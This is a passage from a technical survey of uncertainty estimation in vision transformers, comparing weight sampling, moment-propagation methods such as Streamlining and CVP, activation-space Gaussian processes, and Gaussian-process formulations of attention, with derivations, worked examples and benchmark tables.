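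The random error of the average shrinks with the square root of $M$. If a class probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across sampled networks, the average of four has a standard error of 0.05, and reaching 0.0125 takes 64 passes. Averaging only a few samples can therefore give worse results than using the mean network alone. With the sub-tiny ViT of Wieczorek and colleagues, averaging two samples lowered accuracy from the mean network's 79.9% to 78.3% and coverage at 1% risk from 26.6% to 22.6%. Four samples raised accuracy to 79.3% and coverage to 25.2%, both still below the mean network. Only calibration improved throughout, with ECE falling from 6.92% for the mean network to 2.79% with two samples and 1.21% with four.

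Their ViT-Base needed fewer samples to benefit. Two samples raised its coverage at 1% risk from 52.8% to 54.2%, and four raised it to 56.0%, with ECE falling from 4.64% to 1.99%. But four samples took four times as long as one, which may be too slow for classifying video or screening thousands of scans. This delay is the main reason for replacing the samples with formulas that propagate the mean and variance of every activation through the network in a single pass.

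## Moment propagation through a transformer, layer by layer

Moment propagation computes a mean and a variance for every activation in a single forward pass. Each layer has a formula that converts the means and variances of its inputs into those of its outputs, so the pass ends with a mean and a variance for every logit. The formulas are simple when a layer is linear and its inputs are independent. But much of a ViT is nonlinear, and its activations depend heavily on one another, so every method of this kind makes approximations.

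### From convolutional networks to ViTs

Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton published propagation rules for Gaussian inputs in 1999, and later work applied such rules mostly to small, fully connected networks. *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya, 2019) extended these rules to convolution and pooling. Each convolution kernel has a Gaussian distribution, and the network passes the resulting means and covariances from layer to layer.

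Dera and colleagues also train with the propagated covariance. Their loss scores the correct answer under a Gaussian that has the network's output mean and covariance. For a single output with error $e$ and variance $v$, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln v + \frac{e^2}{2v},$$

which is lowest at $v = e^2$. An error of 0.5 costs 10.2 if the variance is 0.01 but only −0.2 if the variance is 0.25. Training therefore pushes the output variance towards the squared error, and the variance in turn affects which mean weights the network learns.

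In 2023, Karim and Dera extended the same approach to vision transformers in *Robust Bayesian Vision Transformer for Image Analysis and Classification*. Their model, Bayes-ViT, was more accurate than an ordinary ViT on noisy and adversarial images of digits and clothing.

*Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Li, Klasson and colleagues, 2024) separates prediction from training. Its method, usually called Streamlining, starts from any Gaussian distribution over the weights, such as one from IVON or the Laplace approximation, and uses propagation only at test time. Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), which Wieczorek and colleagues introduced in June 2026, also works at test time, but it uses different rules for activation functions and layer normalization and corrects the variances with factors fitted on held-out images.

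### Linear layers

Consider one output of a linear layer, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. If the weights and inputs are all independent, then

$$\mu_y = \sum_i \mu_{w_i}\mu_{x_i} + \mu_b, \qquad v_y = \sum_i \bigl(v_{w_i}\mu_{x_i}^2 + \mu_{w_i}^2 v_{x_i} + v_{w_i}v_{x_i}\bigr) + v_b,$$

where $\mu$ stands for a mean and $v$ for a variance. Take two inputs with means 1 and 2 and variances of 0.1 each. The weights have means 0.5 and −0.3 and variances of 0.04 each, and there is no bias. The output mean is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The uncertain weights contribute 0.04 × (1 + 4) = 0.2 to the variance, the uncertain inputs contribute 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.034, and the products of the two variances add 0.008. The total is 0.242.

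Most of this variance comes from the weights, and that part grows with the size of the inputs. Doubling both input means would raise the first contribution from 0.2 to 0.8. A large output variance can therefore come from large activations alone, even when the image is not unusual.

With independent Gaussian weights, as in IVON, a layer's weights are independent of its inputs, because the inputs depend only on the image and on earlier weights. But the inputs are usually not independent of one another. Suppose a second output uses the same two inputs with weight means of 0.5 and 0.3. The covariance between the outputs is 0.1 × (0.25 − 0.09) = 0.016, or a correlation of 0.07. If the weights had no variance, the correlation would be 0.47. A method that keeps only variances discards this covariance and treats the two outputs as uncorrelated when the next layer adds them.

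Bayes-ViT keeps the covariance. With $\mu_h$ and $\Sigma_h$ as the mean and covariance of the weights leading to output $h$, its rule is

$$\text{Cov}(y_h, y_l) = \begin{cases} \text{tr}(\Sigma_h\Sigma_x) + \mu_h^{\top}\Sigma_x\mu_h + \mu_x^{\top}\Sigma_h\mu_x & h = l,\\ \mu_h^{\top}\Sigma_x\mu_l & h \neq l.\end{cases}$$

The first line has the same three parts as the scalar rule. Bayes-ViT can keep a full covariance matrix for each token because it has only 64 hidden units, so each matrix has 4,096 entries. ViT-Base has 151,296 activations across its 197 tokens. Keeping a full matrix for each token would take 116 million entries per layer in total, and including the covariances between tokens would take about 23 billion. Li and colleagues derive linear rules for full, factorized and diagonal covariances, but in transformers they assume the inputs to each block have no covariances. CVP keeps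 only variances throughout.

The sum of many uncertain products is also not exactly Gaussian. In a simulation with a fully connected network for digits, Li and colleagues found that a Gaussian described individual products of weights and activations reasonably well but missed their skew.

### Activation functions

For an activation function $g$, the usual shortcut replaces the curve with its tangent at the input mean:

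$$\mu_y = g(\mu_x), \qquad v_y = g'(\mu_x)^2\, v_x.$$

Dera and colleagues, Karim and Dera, and Li and colleagues all use this first-order linearization. It works for any differentiable function and is accurate if the input variance is small compared with the curvature of $g$.

It can fail badly when the variance is large. The ReLU function, common in convolutional networks, returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose its input has mean −0.5 and variance 1. The tangent at −0.5 is flat, so linearization gives an output with mean 0 and variance 0. Yet 31% of the input distribution lies above zero and passes through. With $\sigma$ as the input's standard deviation, $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution and $\phi$ as its density, the exact values for a Gaussian input are

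$$\mu_y = \mu_x\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sigma}\right), \qquad v_y = v_x\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sigma}\right) + \mu_y(\mu_x - \mu_y).$$

These give a mean of about 0.198 and a variance of about 0.171. After a ReLU, the output of the linear layer above (mean −0.1, variance 0.242) would have mean 0.150 and variance 0.064. Linearization would again give zero for both the mean and the variance.

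ViTs use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as $x\,\Phi(x)$. Its exact mean is

$$\mu_y = \mu_x\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sqrt{1+v_x}}\right) + \frac{v_x}{\sqrt{1+v_x}}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x}{\sqrt{1+v_x}}\right).$$

For an input with mean −0.5 and variance 1, the exact mean of the GELU output is 0.084, while linearization gives −0.154, which has the wrong sign. CVP uses exact formulas for both the mean and the variance.

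The exact formula is exact only if the input is Gaussian and its variance is correct. If the variance is too large, the formula shifts the mean too far, whereas linearization does not shift it. This may explain a result from Li and colleagues that seems to contradict CVP. In their tests on handwritten digits, using small fully connected networks with a Laplace approximation, exact moments gave 94.9% accuracy and an ECE of 0.498, while linearization gave 97.6% and 0.027.

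### Attention

Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys, applies a softmax, and multiplies the result by uncertain values. Bayes-ViT propagates uncertainty through all three steps. It first applies the linear rule to get a mean and covariance for each query, key and value. It then treats a query and a key as independent vectors and uses the same kind of formula for their dot product. For the softmax, it uses the matrix $J$ of first derivatives at the mean scores:

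$$\mu_a = \text{softmax}(\mu_s), \qquad \Sigma_a = J\,\Sigma_s J^{\top},$$

where $s$ are the scores and $a$ the attention weights. Finally, it multiplies attention weights and values as if they were independent. For one attention weight $a$ and one entry $u$ of a value vector, the variance of the product is

$$\text{Var}(au) = \mu_a^2 v_u + \mu_u^2 v_a + v_a v_u.$$

Two of these independence assumptions are false. Queries and keys come from the same tokens, so they vary together. If a query and a key both equal a number $x$ with mean 1 and variance 0.1, their product has mean 1.1, but the independence rule gives 1. Attention weights and values also depend on the same tokens.

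Streamlining avoids most of these calculations by treating the attention weights as fixed. It computes queries and keys from means only and propagates uncertainty only through the values. If attention weight $a_j$ applies to a value with variance $v_j$, the output variance is $\sum_j a_j^2 v_j$. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and variances of 0.2 and 0.4, the result is 0.49 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.4 = 0.134. CVP uses the same rule.

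The propagated variance leaves out everything the weight distribution implies about changes in the attention pattern. In ViT-Base, the query and key projections hold a sixth of the weights in each layer's large matrices, and the variances of those weights never reach the output. If noise in an image made the attention pattern unstable, the propagated variance would not directly reflect it.

The formula also treats the values of different tokens as independent, although the network multiplies every token by the same uncertain value matrix. If position embeddings are ignored, all patch tokens of a uniform grey image are identical. Their values are therefore identical in every sampled network, and averaging them cannot reduce the variance. But with 196 equal attention weights, the formula divides the variance by 196. Real tokens differ, so the error is smaller, but the propagated variance can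 still be much too low when attention is spread over many tokens.

Keeping the attention weights random can cause the opposite error. In *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026) described versions with random and fixed attention weights for a method that adds uncertainty to a trained network's activations. They found that variances can grow quickly with depth in the random version, because uncertain scores multiply uncertain values and the result feeds the next layer's queries, keys and values. Full covariances might prevent this but would be too large for their transformer language model, so they fixed the attention weights, which is also faster.

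To see how the excess arises, take the attention weights of 0.7 and 0.3 again, and let the two scores be independent, each with variance 0.5. The linearized softmax gives each attention weight a variance of 0.044. If both values have mean 1, the random version of Bergna and colleagues gives an output variance of 0.249. But the attention weights sum to one, so when one rises the other falls by the same amount. Accounting for this gives the correct variance, 0.160. The random version's overestimate can build up over many layers.

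### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a block's output $h(x)$ to its input $x$. Streamlining and CVP add the variances too:

$$\mu_y = \mu_x + \mu_h, \qquad v_y = v_x + v_h.$$

Adding the variances of a block's input and output at a residual connection assumes that the two are independent, which is false because the block computes its output from its input. If the block computes $0.5x$, the sum is $1.5x$ and has a variance of $2.25v_x$, but the rule gives $1.25v_x$. If the block computes $-0.5x$, the rule still gives $1.25v_x$, although the true variance is $0.25v_x$. The rule can never reduce the variance, even when a block cancels part of its input, and ViT-Base applies it 24 times. Li and colleagues call the independence assumption potentially harmful. An exact rule exists if the block is a single linear layer, but ViT blocks are more complicated.

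### Layer normalization

Layer normalization divides a token by the standard deviation of its own entries. That divisor depends on the uncertain entries, so the operation is not linear. Streamlining makes it linear by computing the divisor from the means alone, using their spread $s^2(\mu_x)$. CVP uses the expected spread instead. For a token with $D$ entries and an average variance of $\bar v$,

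$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)] = s^2(\mu_x) + \frac{D-1}{D}\,\bar v.$$

Uncertainty in the entries makes them more spread out on average, and the second term accounts for this. CVP then treats the divisor as a constant. Its output mean is

$$\mu_y = \mu_\gamma \odot \frac{\mu_x - m(\mu_x)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)] + c}} + \mu_\beta,$$

where $m(\mu_x)$ is the average of the means, and $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $c$ are the scale, shift and tiny constant of ordinary layer normalization. The variance follows from the linear rule, including any variance of the scale and shift.

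Suppose a token's four entries have means 1, −1, 1 and −1, each with variance 1. The means have a spread of 1, and the expected spread is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. With a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, Streamlining leaves the means unchanged and gives each entry a variance of 0.75, while CVP shrinks the means to ±0.756 and gives each entry a variance of 0.429.

Layer normalization makes the squares of a token's entries average 1, apart from the effect of the tiny constant. The CVP result is consistent with this, since its squared mean and variance add up to 0.571 + 0.429 = 1. With Streamlining, they add up to 1.75, which is impossible for a normalized token. Replacing the divisor with a constant is still an approximation, but it should work well for the 768 entries of a ViT-Base token, because their spread varies less from sample to sample than the spread of four entries does.

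Wieczorek and colleagues compared CVP and Streamlining with brute-force sampling. In a synthetic test, they drew the entries' means from a standard normal distribution and their variances uniformly between 0 and 5. The correct divisor is then about $\sqrt{1 + 2.5} = 1.87$, but Streamlining uses about 1. CVP's means and variances closely matched those from 4,000 samples. CVP was also closer than Streamlining to the sampled values on real activations from ViT-Base and the other transformers they tested.

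Under this rule, a token with more uncertain entries has smaller means after layer normalization. When this happens to the class token just before the final linear layer, the mean logits usually move closer together and confidence falls. The effect resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image.

The four methods that apply to transformers treat the main layers as follows. GAPA is the method of Bergna and colleagues.

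| Method | Covariances between activations | Attention weights | Activation functions | Divisor in normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-ViT | Kept | Random | Linearized | No explicit rule |
| Streamlining | Dropped between blocks | Fixed | Linearized | From the means |
| CVP | Dropped | Fixed | Exact for Gaussian inputs | From means and variances |
| GAPA | Dropped | Fixed | Linearized, with added variance | From means and variances, for the variance only |

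### The output softmax

The last step turns uncertain logits into class probabilities. CVP draws random logits from the propagated Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the results. This takes very little compute because each draw contains only one number per class and needs no additional pass through the network.

Streamlining uses a closed formula called the probit approximation. In the version that Bergna and colleagues give, each mean logit $\mu_k$ with variance $v_k$ becomes

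$$\frac{\mu_k}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_k/8}}$$

before the softmax. Mean logits of 2, 1 and 0 without any variance give a top probability of 0.67. If each logit has a variance of 4, the divisor is 1.60 and the top probability falls to 0.55.

Both approaches treat the logits as independent when only their variances are available, even though all the logits are computed from the same class token. If a sampled network raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, but this shift still adds to each logit's variance. The final probabilities can therefore be less confident than those averaged over complete sampled networks.

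### When the covariance cannot change the label

In a fully linearized method, the propagated mean is the output of the mean network, the ordinary network with each weight set to its mean. Both start from the same input, since the mean at the input is the image itself. A linear layer multiplies the mean by the mean weights, and a linearized activation function returns $g(\mu_x)$. Attention uses mean queries, keys and values, residual connections add means, and layer normalization with its divisor computed from the means returns $\text{LN}(\mu_x)$. These are the same operations the mean network applies, and none of them uses a variance, so the propagated means match the mean network after every layer, including at the logits.

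The covariance therefore cannot change which class has the highest mean logit. Multiplying every weight variance by a thousand would greatly increase the reported uncertainty but leave that class the same. Li and colleagues note the same property in their regression experiments, where their predicted mean equals that of the network with mean weights.

If three or more logits have very different variances, averaging the final softmax over random logits can give the highest probability to a class that does not have the highest mean logit. The probit formula can also change the order of the classes, because it divides each logit by a different number. In practice, this seems to matter little. With the small ViT on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 79.8% for Streamlining and 79.9% for the mean network.

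At test time, the covariance cannot alter the mean features under the published rules for Bayes-ViT or for the convolutional network of Dera and colleagues. Even that network's pooling rule selects the largest mean. Karim and Dera nonetheless suggest that the propagated uncertainty makes Bayes-ViT robust by preserving important features and filtering out those damaged by an attack. Dera and colleagues similarly explain their network's robustness by saying that features count according to their confidence. If Bayes-ViT classifies more attacked images correctly, it must be because training produced better mean weights, unless its unstated rules for layer normalization or residual connections use the variance. Anyone with the trained model could check this by discarding the covariances and classifying the same images again.

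Linearization can still improve the predicted probabilities. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet, using a distribution over weights only in the attention layers of its last two blocks. They compared Streamlining with averaging the predictions of 50 sampled networks. On CIFAR-100 with an IVON distribution, both methods were 88.5% accurate, but Streamlining reduced the ECE from 0.047 with sampling to 0.023, and the NLL from 0.568 to 0.451. With a Laplace approximation, it reduced the ECE from 0.114 to 0.017. On photographs of textures, it reduced the ECE from 0.308 to 0.041 with Laplace, but only from 0.032 to 0.031 with IVON.

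Much of this improvement may come from a factor that Li and colleagues fitted on validation images to rescale Streamlining's predicted variance. They describe no such correction for sampling, and the largest improvements occurred where the sampled predictions were worst calibrated. The gains therefore do not show that propagation approximates the Bayesian average better than 50 samples do.

### Scaling the variances inside the network

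CVP's exact activation rule and its normalization rule both let the variance change the mean. Its predictions can therefore differ from those of the mean network, as the Bayesian average does. These rules also make variance errors more harmful. If an earlier layer overestimates the variance, the next GELU shifts its mean too far, and the error affects all later computations.

To limit such errors, CVP multiplies the variances by learned positive factors just before selected activation functions and normalization layers. In the ReLU example, a factor of 0.25 would reduce the input variance from 1 to 0.25 and the output mean from 0.198 to 0.042. Streamlining has only one factor, applied at the logits, so it cannot affect the means computed in earlier layers. Wieczorek and colleagues fit CVP's factors by minimizing NLL on held-out images, with the network's weights frozen. They describe the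 best placement of the factors as an open question.

The factors differ considerably between layers. In the small ViT and several other models, they often increase in the last one or two layers. Some logit factors in vision-language models are extreme, above 100 in one case and below 0.1 in another. Such values suggest that the uncorrected variances can be far from those that give good predictions, and that CVP is partly an approximation to sampling and partly a fitted calibration method.

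### CVP's results on two vision transformers

Wieczorek and colleagues tested CVP on their two IVON-trained ViTs, the ViT-Base fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and the small 1.8-million-parameter model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The results below are averages over ten training runs. Time is relative to one sampled network, and AURC (lower is better) is in percent.

ViT-Base on CIFAR-100:

| Method | Time | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk | NLL | ECE |
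|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.42 | 52.8% | 0.49 | 4.64% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.9 | 87.2% | 2.46 | 51.9% | 0.47 | 2.80% |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 87.0% | 2.47 | 54.2% | 0.49 | 2.69% |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 87.5% | 2.32 | 56.0% | 0.46 | 1.99% |
| Streamlining | 2.3 | 87.2% | 2.48 | 51.3% | 0.48 | 3.01% |
| CVP | 2.6 | 88.1% | 2.16 | 56.9% | 0.42 | 1.91% |

Small ViT on CIFAR-10:

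| Method | Time | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean network | 0.9 | 79.9% | 5.84 | 26.6% | 0.63 | 6.92% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.9 | 79.9% | 5.78 | 27.7% | 0.58 | 1.11% |
| Two samples | 2.0 | 78.3% | 6.70 | 22.6% | 0.64 | 2.79% |
| Four samples | 4.0 | 79.3% | 6.14 | 25.2% | 0.61 | 1.21% |
| Streamlining | 2.0 | 79.8% | 5.71 | 28.9% | 0.58 | 1.06% |
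| CVP | 2.2 | 80.3% | 5.52 | 28.9% | 0.56 | 0.91% |

On CIFAR-100, CVP's coverage at a 1% error rate was 4.1 percentage points higher than the mean network's. It also classified about 90 more of the 10,000 test images correctly. Streamlining had much the same effect as temperature scaling. Its calibration was better than the mean network's, but its coverage was slightly lower and it required more than twice the computation.

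CVP's lead over four samples is clearer in accuracy, AURC and NLL than in coverage and ECE. Coverage was 56.9% for CVP and 56.0% for four samples, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.5 points. That difference is within the noise, as is the difference in ECE. CVP took about two thirds as long as four samples.

On the small ViT, Streamlining raised coverage from 26.6% to 28.9%, the same as CVP, although Wieczorek and colleagues say that it does not improve selective prediction over the mean network, which is true of their averages across all models. Streamlining predicts almost the same labels as the mean network, but its variance differs from image to image, so the order of the confidences can change. Temperature scaling brought most of the improvement in ECE, from 6.92% to 1.11%, without a weight distribution or any extra time at prediction.

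CVP can beat the sampling it approximates partly because an average of only two or four networks is noisy. CVP's factors were also fitted to held-out labels, whereas the sampled predictions were not calibrated. Comparing CVP with temperature-scaled averages of many more samples would separate these two effects.

CVP stores a variance for each weight and activation, which roughly doubles the memory for a forward pass, and it needs held-out images for calibration. Wieczorek and colleagues tested it only with IVON distributions and not on noisy or adversarial images. They leave the detection of unfamiliar images to future work. Better coverage on clean CIFAR images is therefore weak evidence that the propagated variance rises when a sensor fails or an attacker alters the pixels.

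### Which parts of CVP matter

Wieczorek and colleagues removed one component of CVP at a time and report the results as averages over six benchmarks. Only two of these are the ViT experiments above. The others use a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) on ImageNet and vision-language transformers that answer questions about images.

| Version | Accuracy | AURC | Coverage at 1% risk | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
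| Full CVP | 78.8% | 6.20 | 28.7% | 2.19% |
| Streamlining's normalization rule | 78.6% | 6.34 | 26.0% | 2.06% |
| Linearized activation functions | 78.6% | 6.29 | 28.2% | 3.52% |
| One factor at the logits only | 78.3% | 6.48 | 26.4% | 2.24% |
| No scaling factors | 78.4% | 6.46 | 27.3% | 4.06% |
| Streamlining | 78.4% | 6.39 | 25.7% | 2.83% |
| Streamlining with per-layer factors | 78.4% | 6.35 | 26.8% | 2.87% |

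The normalization rule matters most for coverage, which falls by 2.7 points without it. The exact activation moments contribute little to coverage but a lot to calibration. Returning to Streamlining's normalization rule slightly improved the ECE, so calibration and the ranking of images again changed in opposite directions.

The per-layer factors appear to be essential. With only one factor, at the logits, CVP had a worse AURC than Streamlining (6.48 versus 6.39), even though its formulas are more accurate. This fits Li and colleagues' earlier finding that exact moments can do worse than linearization. Letting the variance change the mean helps only if the variance is roughly the right size, and the independence assumptions do not ensure that. Adding the per-layer factors to Streamlining improved its AURC only to 6.35, so the factors alone are not enough.

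### Uncertainty in the activations

All these methods need a distribution over the weights. Bergna and colleagues' method, Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), instead adds uncertainty directly to the activations of a trained network, without retraining or labels. A Gaussian process (GP) is a distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every input.

GAPA first runs training inputs through the frozen network and stores the values that enter selected activation functions. It then replaces each of these functions with a GP whose mean is the original function. Since the stored examples lie exactly on that function, conditioning the GP on them leaves the mean unchanged. The variance at a new point $z$ is

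$$v(z) = k(z,z) - k_z^{\top}(K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}k_z.$$

The kernel $k$ measures the similarity of two points. $k_z$ contains the similarities between $z$ and the stored points, $K$ contains those among the stored points, and $\sigma_n^2$ is a small constant for numerical stability. With one stored point and a negligible constant, the variance is zero at that point, 63% of its maximum one length scale away, and close to its maximum far away. The uncertainty measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data.

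An exact GP over all stored activations would be too slow, so GAPA groups them into clusters, keeps the cluster centres, and uses only the 50 centres nearest to each new point. Using fewer points can only raise a GP's variance, so any error from this step overstates the uncertainty. GAPA sets the length scale and the maximum variance from simple statistics of the training data and activations.

The remaining layers propagate the variance with linear rules and linearized activation functions. If a later layer also has a GP, its variance adds to the incoming variance. For RMSNorm, a form of layer normalization that does not subtract the mean, GAPA includes the incoming variance in the divisor when it calculates the output variance, but not when it calculates the output mean. GAPA therefore preserves the original network's mean predictions, whereas CVP deliberately changes them.

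The evidence on images comes from fully connected and convolutional networks. With a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, GAPA separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.924 for the original network. Test time rose from 0.95 to 3.30 seconds. A more elaborate Laplace method reached an AUROC of 0.960 and a better NLL (0.188, compared with 0.230 for GAPA and 0.252 for the original network), but it took 364 seconds.

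Bergna and colleagues also applied GAPA to the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B and tried to distinguish passages from two text collections. GAPA's epistemic uncertainty separated the two collections better than the entropy of the original predictions, even when they scaled those predictions with the temperature that worked best on the test data. The result depended on which layer received the GP, and performance dropped in the middle of the network. They did not test a ViT. Applying GAPA to one would also mean choosing among its layers, and it would require storing activations for many patches of every training image, which matters because memory is already the method's main limitation.

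## Treating attention as a Gaussian process

GAPA attaches Gaussian processes (GPs) to the activation functions of a trained network. Other methods put them in the attention layers, where the formula for the output resembles the one for a GP's mean. Each attention head then gives a mean and a variance for every token, without a distribution over the network's weights. But most of these methods replace the softmax inside attention, so they cannot reuse the weights of a pretrained ViT. Nearly all the evidence on images therefore comes from small transformers trained from scratch.

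### From attention to a posterior mean

GAPA uses a GP only for its variance, but the comparison with attention starts from the mean. Given noisy observations $y$ at the training inputs $K$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior at the test inputs $Q$ has the mean and covariance

$$m = \mathcal{K}_{QK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \Sigma = \mathcal{K}_{QQ} - \mathcal{K}_{QK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathcal{K}_{KQ},$$

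where each entry of $\mathcal{K}_{QK}$ is the kernel $\kappa$ between one test input and one training input, which is the covariance of the function's values at those inputs. The formula for $\Sigma$ is GAPA's variance formula, written for several inputs at once.

The softmax matrix in ordinary attention measures how similar each query is to each key, and a kernel matrix can do the same job. Replacing one with the other gives kernel attention, $\mathcal{K}_{QK}V$, which Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and colleagues studied in 2019. Now let the keys be the training inputs, each column of the value matrix a set of observations, and the queries the test inputs. Only the inverse matrix is still missing, and inserting it gives

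$$Y = \mathcal{K}_{QK}(\mathcal{K}_{KK} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}V.$$

The covariance formula stays the same, and its diagonal holds one variance per token. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. The inverse corrects for keys that repeat each other. If two keys coincide with the query and each has a value of 1, kernel attention outputs 2. With the inverse and a noise variance of 0.1, the output is 0.95.

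*Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* (Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to treat attention as a Gaussian process, which leaves kernel attention unchanged. When queries and keys are identical, it defines the observations as $Z = (\mathcal{K} + \sigma^2 I)V$. The inverse in the posterior mean then cancels, leaving $\mathcal{K}V$, the kernel attention output. Every such output is therefore the posterior mean for some set of observations, so the variance formula can be used. That does not make the variance informative, because the observations are constructed to produce the output.

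### A two-token example

Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional keys at −1 and 1, with values of 1 and 3. The kernel is $\exp(-(a-b)^2/2)$ and the noise variance is 0.1. The kernel between the two keys is $e^{-2} = 0.135$, so the matrix to invert has 1.1 on its diagonal and 0.135 elsewhere. The table compares the results for three queries with those of ordinary softmax attention.

| Query | Kernel with each key | GP mean | GP variance | Softmax output |
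|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 and 1 | 2.73 | 0.09 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 0.607 and 0.607 | 1.96 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.0003 and 0.135 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 3.00 |

The query at 3 is far from both keys, so its GP mean falls towards zero and its variance rises almost to 1, the variance without any observations. Softmax attention divides the similarities by their sum, which hides the fact that both are small. It gives the nearer key a weight of 0.998 and outputs almost exactly that key's value.

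The values do not appear in the variance formula, so all three variances would stay the same if the second value were 300. The "training inputs" are the tokens of the image that the network is classifying, so the variance measures how isolated a query is among the keys of its own image. A strange image whose patches all resemble one another could therefore have very low variance, unless the method also compares its tokens with something learned from the training set.

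### Why the methods tie queries and keys

If a GP describes a function of the token $x$, its covariance must be symmetric in the tokens, so the similarity of token $a$ to token $b$ must equal that of $b$ to $a$. Separate query and key projections break this symmetry, because $\kappa(x_aW_Q, x_bW_K)$ generally differs from $\kappa(x_bW_Q, x_aW_K)$. The simplest remedy is to use one projection for both. Attention then loses some flexibility, since one patch can no longer be highly relevant to another without the reverse also being true.

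Tying the projections also rules out the distant query in the example. Every query now coincides with its own token's key, and additional keys can only lower the variance. With a noise variance of 0.1, no token can have a variance above 0.1/1.1 = 0.091. An isolated token still has a higher variance than one with many close neighbours, but the difference is less than 0.091.

The need for tied query and key projections comes from defining the GP on the tokens before projection, not from GP regression itself. The formulas above also hold when queries and keys come from different projections, provided that one kernel compares all the projected points.

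### Sparse Gaussian Process Attention

A sparse GP summarises its training data with a few inducing points and learns the mean and covariance of the function's values there. Chen and Li (2023), in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*, used this idea to build Sparse Gaussian Process Attention (SGPA). In their first version, the keys are the inducing points. The mean is the kernel attention output, and the covariance is

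$$\Sigma = \mathcal{K}_{QQ} + \mathcal{K}_{QK}\,\mathcal{K}_{KK}^{-1}(S - \mathcal{K}_{KK})\,\mathcal{K}_{KK}^{-1}\,\mathcal{K}_{KQ},$$

where $S$ is the learned covariance at the inducing points. With tied projections, queries and keys are identical and the whole expression reduces to $S$. The kernel drops out, and the uncertainty is whatever covariance the network produces for that image. Because the keys change with every image, each head must also invert a new matrix every time, at a cost that grows with the cube of the number of tokens $n$. This version reached only 64.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

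The version that Chen and Li adopted reached 77.9%. It adds a set of learned global keys shared by all images. The mean still uses the image's own keys, with correction terms for the global ones. The covariance uses only the global keys, which replace $K$ in the formula above, so the network can invert their matrix once, after training. With $m$ global keys, the computation per image grows as $n^2m$.

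Global keys also make the variance more informative. Chen and Li describe them as a summary of the training set, so a token that resembles none of them has a high variance even if it resembles the rest of its image. However, the kernel compares learned features, so a strange patch can still be close to a global key and get a low variance, as with last-layer Laplace. Chen and Li acknowledge that it is unclear what similarity means for such features.

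SGPA removes the cubic scaling but keeps the tied projections. It is also slow. Each head sends a random sample from its Gaussian to the next layer, and the final prediction averages ten passes through the network. On one graphics card, a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images took 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.23 seconds for ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout. One training epoch took 139 seconds, compared with 31 for an ordinary network.

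### Two ways to separate queries and keys

Kernel-eigen pair attention (KEP-SVGP), which Yingyi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, derives two symmetric matrices from an asymmetric similarity matrix $\mathcal{K}_{QK}$. For example, if $\mathcal{K}_{QK}$ has the rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8), it cannot be a covariance because it is not symmetric. But $\mathcal{K}_{QK}\mathcal{K}_{QK}^{\top}$, with rows (0.85, 0.61) and (0.61, 0.89), and $\mathcal{K}_{QK}^{\top}\mathcal{K}_{QK}$, with rows (1.06, 0.58) and (0.58, 0.68), are both valid covariances. KEP-SVGP builds a separate GP from each, then adds or concatenates their outputs.

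To limit the cost, the method uses a singular value decomposition, which breaks the similarity matrix into pairs of query and key patterns of decreasing strength. It keeps the $s$ strongest pairs. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, give the posterior of the first GP as

$$\mathcal{N}\bigl(E\Lambda^{-1}\mu,\; E\Lambda^{-2}SE^{\top}\bigr).$$

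Each row of $E$ contains one token's projections onto the $s$ patterns, $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the patterns' strengths, and $\mu$ and $S$ are learned. Inverting a diagonal matrix is trivial, so no step here is cubic in $n$. If the method adds the two outputs, the computation after the projections grows linearly with $n$. Concatenating them instead requires a learned $n \times 2n$ matrix, so the computation grows at least quadratically.

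This variance does not follow the distance rule of the two-token example. If a token's projections onto all the retained patterns are near zero, its variance is also near zero, so a low variance in KEP-SVGP need not mean that the token is familiar.

Bui and colleagues separate queries and keys with correlated GPs. They start from one hidden random function $z_o$ and define a query function $z_o(xW_Q)$ and a key function $z_o(xW_K)$, each with its own scale. The two functions are correlated because they share $z_o$, but their cross-covariance need not be symmetric. The attention output is the expected value of the query function given observations of the key function:

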